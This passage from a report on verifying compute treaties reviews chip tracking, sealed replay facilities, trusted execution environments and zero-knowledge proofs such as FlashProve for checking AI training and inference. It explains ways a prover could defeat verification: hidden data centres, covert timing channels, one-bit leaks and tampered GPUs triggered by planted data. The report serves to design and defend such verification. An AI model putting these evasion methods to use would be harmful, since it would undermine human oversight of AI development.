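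Replaying the inference would confirm which model wrote the text, but not what the operator did with it. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies log whether each inference job's output feeds into training. They also count inference that supports developing better models as capabilities research. The auditor would still have to trace the text after it left the chips, which is harder than checking how the chips produced it.

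Audits of finished models can't rule out undeclared training either, because auditors can examine only the models they know about. Audits also show what a model can do, but not how much compute its training used.

### Chips at undeclared sites

All these measures apply only to chips that the verifier can find. If a government runs a second data centre in secret, the accounts for the first can still balance. The verifier has no power meter at the hidden site and receives no transcripts from it to replay.

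Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training methods let many small sites train a single model. Ten sites with 5,000 GPUs each would together have as many GPUs as the reference run. The most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could start tracking them there.

Inspectors could start by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They could also estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, since a longer distance means a longer delay. Each chip would need a secret key that its owner can't extract, and existing chips may not be secure enough to protect one. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture until destruction.

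Chips sold before tracking began are the hardest to find. Inspectors may have to rely on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, including the people who build data centers or supply their electricity. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. If inspectors missed 1% of those, about 40,000 GPUs would be unaccounted for. If these were as fast as the reference run's GPUs, they could repeat the run in about 72 days.

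## Can re-execution be done without revealing the model?

A prover can let others check its work without giving them the model, either by running the replay in a sealed facility on its own site or by replacing the replay with a cryptographic proof. Engineers have tested parts of both approaches, mostly on inference, but have not published a test of either on a large training run.

Blockchain schemes mostly don't need to hide the model, because their inputs aren't secret. In SEDULity, every miner that checks a block downloads the starting weights and the data. A company that has spent $139 million on the reference run won't send its weights and data to a rival government. Checking only a few segments doesn't help much, because every checkpoint contains a complete copy of the weights, and one from the last day of training is almost as valuable as the finished model.

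### A sealed audit facility

Cankaya's working paper assumes that neither side can be trusted. The prover may be hiding forbidden work, and the verifier may be trying to steal the prover's weights, code and data. Under this design, an audit has six steps:

1. **Commitment.** The verifier receives the network taps' hashes. The prover keeps the matching data and a list of what it says each group of hashes represents.
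2. **Challenge.** The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a one-way optical link.
3. **Supply.** The prover feeds in the matching data and the details needed for a replay. The facility has at least three small computer clusters, and an optical splitter gives each the same input. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
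4. **Replay.** Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether it followed the agreed rules.
5. **Comparison.** The facility releases a result only if all the clusters agree.
6. **Disclosure.** If there is no problem, the verifier may receive nothing more than the hashes it chose. If the work broke a rule, the result could point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

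The prover fails immediately if it can't supply data that matches a hash. If the replay doesn't match the record, or the clusters produce different results, the two sides investigate.

The verifier's cluster handles the prover's secrets, so the prover has to control everything that leaves it. A malicious cluster could hide a message in the timing of its result or in tiny changes to the light that carries it. The prover therefore passes the result through a gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends the result on at a random time. The verifier gets a copy of what the gateway sent, so it can tell whether the prover changed the result.

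One small leak remains, because the verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer to stop the result from leaving, and the verifier would learn one bit of information from the missing result. A verifier could never steal 2 terabytes of weights this way, but one bit could reveal, for example, whether a certain customer's name appears in the data. Cankaya proposes treating such faults as suspicious once they exceed a set number.

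Nuclear inspectors have used a similar system, called CIVET, which analyzes secret radiation measurements from warheads and shows inspectors only a yes-or-no conclusion. But after three decades of research, rival states still have no accepted way to build complex electronics that both can trust. The audit facility therefore gives each side its own computers. Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as splitters made by fusing glass fibers, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

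### Hiding the expected answer

A verifier may not fully trust even its own cluster, because replaying AI work takes fast GPUs with complicated software, and the prover might have tampered with them before they arrived. Cankaya therefore pairs the GPUs with a much simpler computer that is easier to secure. The simple computer gives the GPUs the inputs to a calculation but not the result that the prover recorded. It then compares the GPUs' result with the recorded one.

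Suppose the prover has invented checkpoint 401 and planted malicious software in the verifier's GPUs. If the GPUs received checkpoint 401, the software could return it as the result of the replay, which would then appear to match. The software can't do this if the GPUs receive only checkpoint 400 and the training data.

This protection is incomplete because the prover supplies the inputs. The prover could hide a signal in the training data that makes the malicious software return a particular false result, such as the old weights unchanged. The other clusters should catch this if the prover hasn't tampered with them too, which is a good reason to buy the three clusters from different suppliers.

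### Making different machines agree

Using different hardware brings back nondeterminism. Three honest clusters could replay the same segment and get slightly different weights, so the facility would release nothing and start an investigation. Accepting small differences would prevent some false alarms, but it would also let a dishonest prover hide information in the last digits of its numbers.

Cankaya proposes that the prover avoid operations whose order varies from run to run and record everything else that affects rounding. The record would include the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size and how the prover divided the model among its GPUs. Only the batch size changes during inference, so the prover needs to log only one whole number for each forward pass. A different type of machine can then imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated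 this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using an emulator that is not yet optimized for speed.

A slow emulator may be good enough for a few replies from a model, but a training segment contains far more arithmetic. At the speed of the Hawkeye simulator, a single step of the reference run would take about 1,100 years on one processor. The clusters could instead use the same type of GPU as the prover, with the expected answers hidden. This would be much faster, but a weakness in that GPU could affect all three clusters at once.

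The facility would also have to be larger than the one Cankaya envisions, which might fill only three server racks. Suppose each party had one rack of 72 GPUs, as fast as the reference run's and with enough memory. Replaying one 100-step segment would take about four days, and 300 segments would take more than three years. To finish in 58 days, each party would need about 1,500 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, the three replays together would cost about $12.6 million, or 9% of the run's cost.

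A mismatch would be hard to explain even with enough GPUs. It might come from cheating, a silent hardware error or a mistake in the replay software. Engineers would normally look at the data to find the cause, but the verifier's engineers are not allowed to see it. Cankaya says the two sides would need to agree in advance on how much more the prover must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

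### Pilot systems

Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking generated text when the replay doesn't match exactly. Amodo's description of the pilot includes no measurements, so it is not yet known how often the system would detect cheating or wrongly flag an honest operator.

Amodo has begun testing individual parts. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* compares three ways to hash network data: on an ordinary processor, with software that speeds up packet handling, and on a separate processor built for network traffic. The taps have to keep up with the network because any data they miss has no commitment, and the verifier can't ask for it later. Amodo has also run early experiments on wiping a machine's memory, which would remove hidden models or data.

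Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. According to Amodo, a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such a test is more informative than a demonstration with an honest operator.

For inference, Cankaya suggests a separate monitored boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, with only text and other small files crossing it. A training run may need one boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the fast links between its chips.

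### Trusting the chip instead

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip runs a program there and signs a statement identifying the program, with a key the manufacturer built in. A verifier that trusts the chip can rely on this statement without seeing the model or replaying the work.

This may suit a customer who already trusts the chip's manufacturer. But under a treaty between rival states, one state would often have to trust a company based in the other. Cankaya doubts that commercial suppliers can protect their products from foreign governments, let alone from their own. Inspecting the chip might not reveal tampering either, because researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the impurities in the silicon, and these changes are nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

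Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), make a similar objection. They estimate that designing, certifying and installing new verification chips would take six to ten years.

### Replacing replay with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for a shared facility. The prover keeps its data and sends the verifier a proof of a statement with this form:

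C(x, w) = y

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the prover knows a secret input that, together with a public input, makes a known calculation produce a given public output. It reveals nothing else about the secret input. For a language model, the calculation could be the forward pass, the public input the prompt, the output the reply and the secret input the weights. A commitment to the weights, published earlier, ensures that they are those of the agreed model.

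Many of these proofs rely on a fact about polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 5. Two different polynomials whose highest power is at most d have the same value at no more than d points. The prover encodes all the intermediate results of its calculation as polynomials, and the rules of the calculation become equations between them. If one result is wrong, the two sides of some equation differ at almost every point, so checking one random point nearly always reveals the mistake. If d is one million and there are 10^19 possible points, the chance of missing the mistake is at most one in ten trillion.

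The prover has to commit to the polynomials before anyone knows which point the verifier will check. It also adds random terms so that the checked values reveal nothing about the weights. Many systems calculate the point by hashing the commitments instead of having the verifier choose it. A cheating prover could keep changing its commitments until it got a point where the check passed, but at these odds it would need about ten trillion attempts, and real systems make success much less likely.

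A proof can expose a single wrong operation, while 300 replays would probably miss a single false segment among 10,000. But the prover has to do much more computation. Cankaya reports that one system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Proving training is harder because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that proves one LoRA fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For full training, they cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, the reference run would cost about $70 trillion.

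### FlashProve

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

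The provider first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider can then answer requests normally and make the proofs later. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

Making the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating the text with vLLM, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. These figures compare slightly different versions of the model, since the proofs used 4-bit weights and vLLM ran an 8-bit version (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

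FlashProve is still about 40 times faster per token than the zkLLM result, although some of the difference comes from its newer GPU. It is also fast enough for spot checks, since one H100 could prove about 9,300 full-length requests a day. If a verifier chose that many requests at random after the provider had committed to its replies, and every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of the replies were false.

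FlashProve can't yet handle a request longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out most work with long documents or large programs. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure. But according to Pogorelec, they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system.

FlashProve also doesn't cover the backward pass or weight updates. Even if proving those had the same 72-fold overhead, proving every step of the reference run would cost about $10 billion, so a proof of training would have to rely on sampling as well.

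### A proposal for proving training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for verifying the pre-training of dense models. The prover would commit to its starting weights, dataset and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its GPUs would hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and network taps would hash the messages between servers.

When an auditor picks a step, the prover would repeat it on its own GPUs and give the intermediate results to a program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This program would check that the results match the earlier hashes, then test randomly chosen operations. For a matrix multiplication, it might recompute one entry of the answer. It would then produce a proof that the checks passed, which the auditor could verify without seeing the intermediate results.

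Proving only a few chosen operations avoids most of the work of proving a whole step. The program would also imitate the GPU's floating-point arithmetic. Earlier systems instead convert the model to whole numbers, which changes the results slightly. That matters little for one reply, but the proof is of a different calculation from the one the GPUs did, and in training the differences could grow from step to step.

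The proposal combines some measurements with many projections:

| Part of the system | Overhead reported so far | Overhead projected for a 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2%, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Keeping the weights from the last 100 steps | None reported | Less than 0.1% |
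| Total for the prover's training cluster | None reported | About 2–10% |

For the reference run, 2% to 10% would be about $3 million to $14 million, excluding the cost of making the proofs. When GPUs in one server share the work of each layer, the existing settings for repeatable results reduce their communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The total depends on solving this problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to do so but leave the cost out of their total.

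Storing the weights from 100 steps of the reference run would take 200 terabytes but cover only about eight minutes of training. To answer a challenge about an older step, the prover would have to store far more data or recompute the step from an earlier checkpoint.

By the proposal's estimate, a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centers. These are serious gaps because developers of leading models now widely use mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning.

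### Correct execution and compute

None of these methods directly measures how much computation the prover's chips did, and a sealed replay is no stronger evidence of compute than an open one. The network taps help, however, because they connect the record to data that left particular machines at a particular time.

A FlashProve proof shows that a committed model gives a particular reply. Since the model's design is public, a verifier can estimate that the ordinary method uses about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP for a 1,024-token request. But, as with a replay, the verifier can't tell which chips did the work or when, or rule out a faster method.

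The training proposal comes closer to what a regulator needs. The prover could keep a running total of the operations in its declared procedure and prove that the total stayed below a limit. This would support an upper bound on the compute used in that run, but it would not count a second run on servers without taps.

Secrecy also makes it easier to inflate a claim that training used at least a certain amount of compute. A verifier that can read the training code may notice that it also trains a useless second model, but the training proposal keeps the description of the procedure private. The proof would therefore have to show that the hidden code does no wasted work, which is harder to define than a correct multiplication. In the sealed facility, an approved program could inspect the code and report only its conclusion.

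### Cost, trust and readiness

| Method | Main cost | What the two sides have to trust | Readiness for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed replay | Several replays of each sample, plus guards and secure equipment | Their own computers, the optical parts and physical security | A design, with pilots focused on inference |
| Trusted execution environment | Little extra computation | The chip's manufacturer and its suppliers | Not ready for use between rival states |
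| FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time of each reply it proves | The cryptography and the checking software | Inference only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Projected at 2–10% of training, plus the proofs | The cryptography, the checking software and the network taps | About three years from a proof of concept, by its designers' estimate |

Sealed replay is probably the closest to usable for training, because it needs no new cryptography and can run ordinary training code. Its problems are mostly in engineering and security. Zero-knowledge proofs require much less trust between the parties, so they would be the better choice if they took far less computation to produce. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described rapid progress over the previous two years in reducing the computation needed to prove inference.

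For now, a determined state could probably defeat the available tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to govern inference and rated none adequate against a highly capable state. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers. Verifying inference would let some of them reopen. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting nearly all effort into verifying inference, because a treaty that permits training up to a FLOP limit would require verifying training too.
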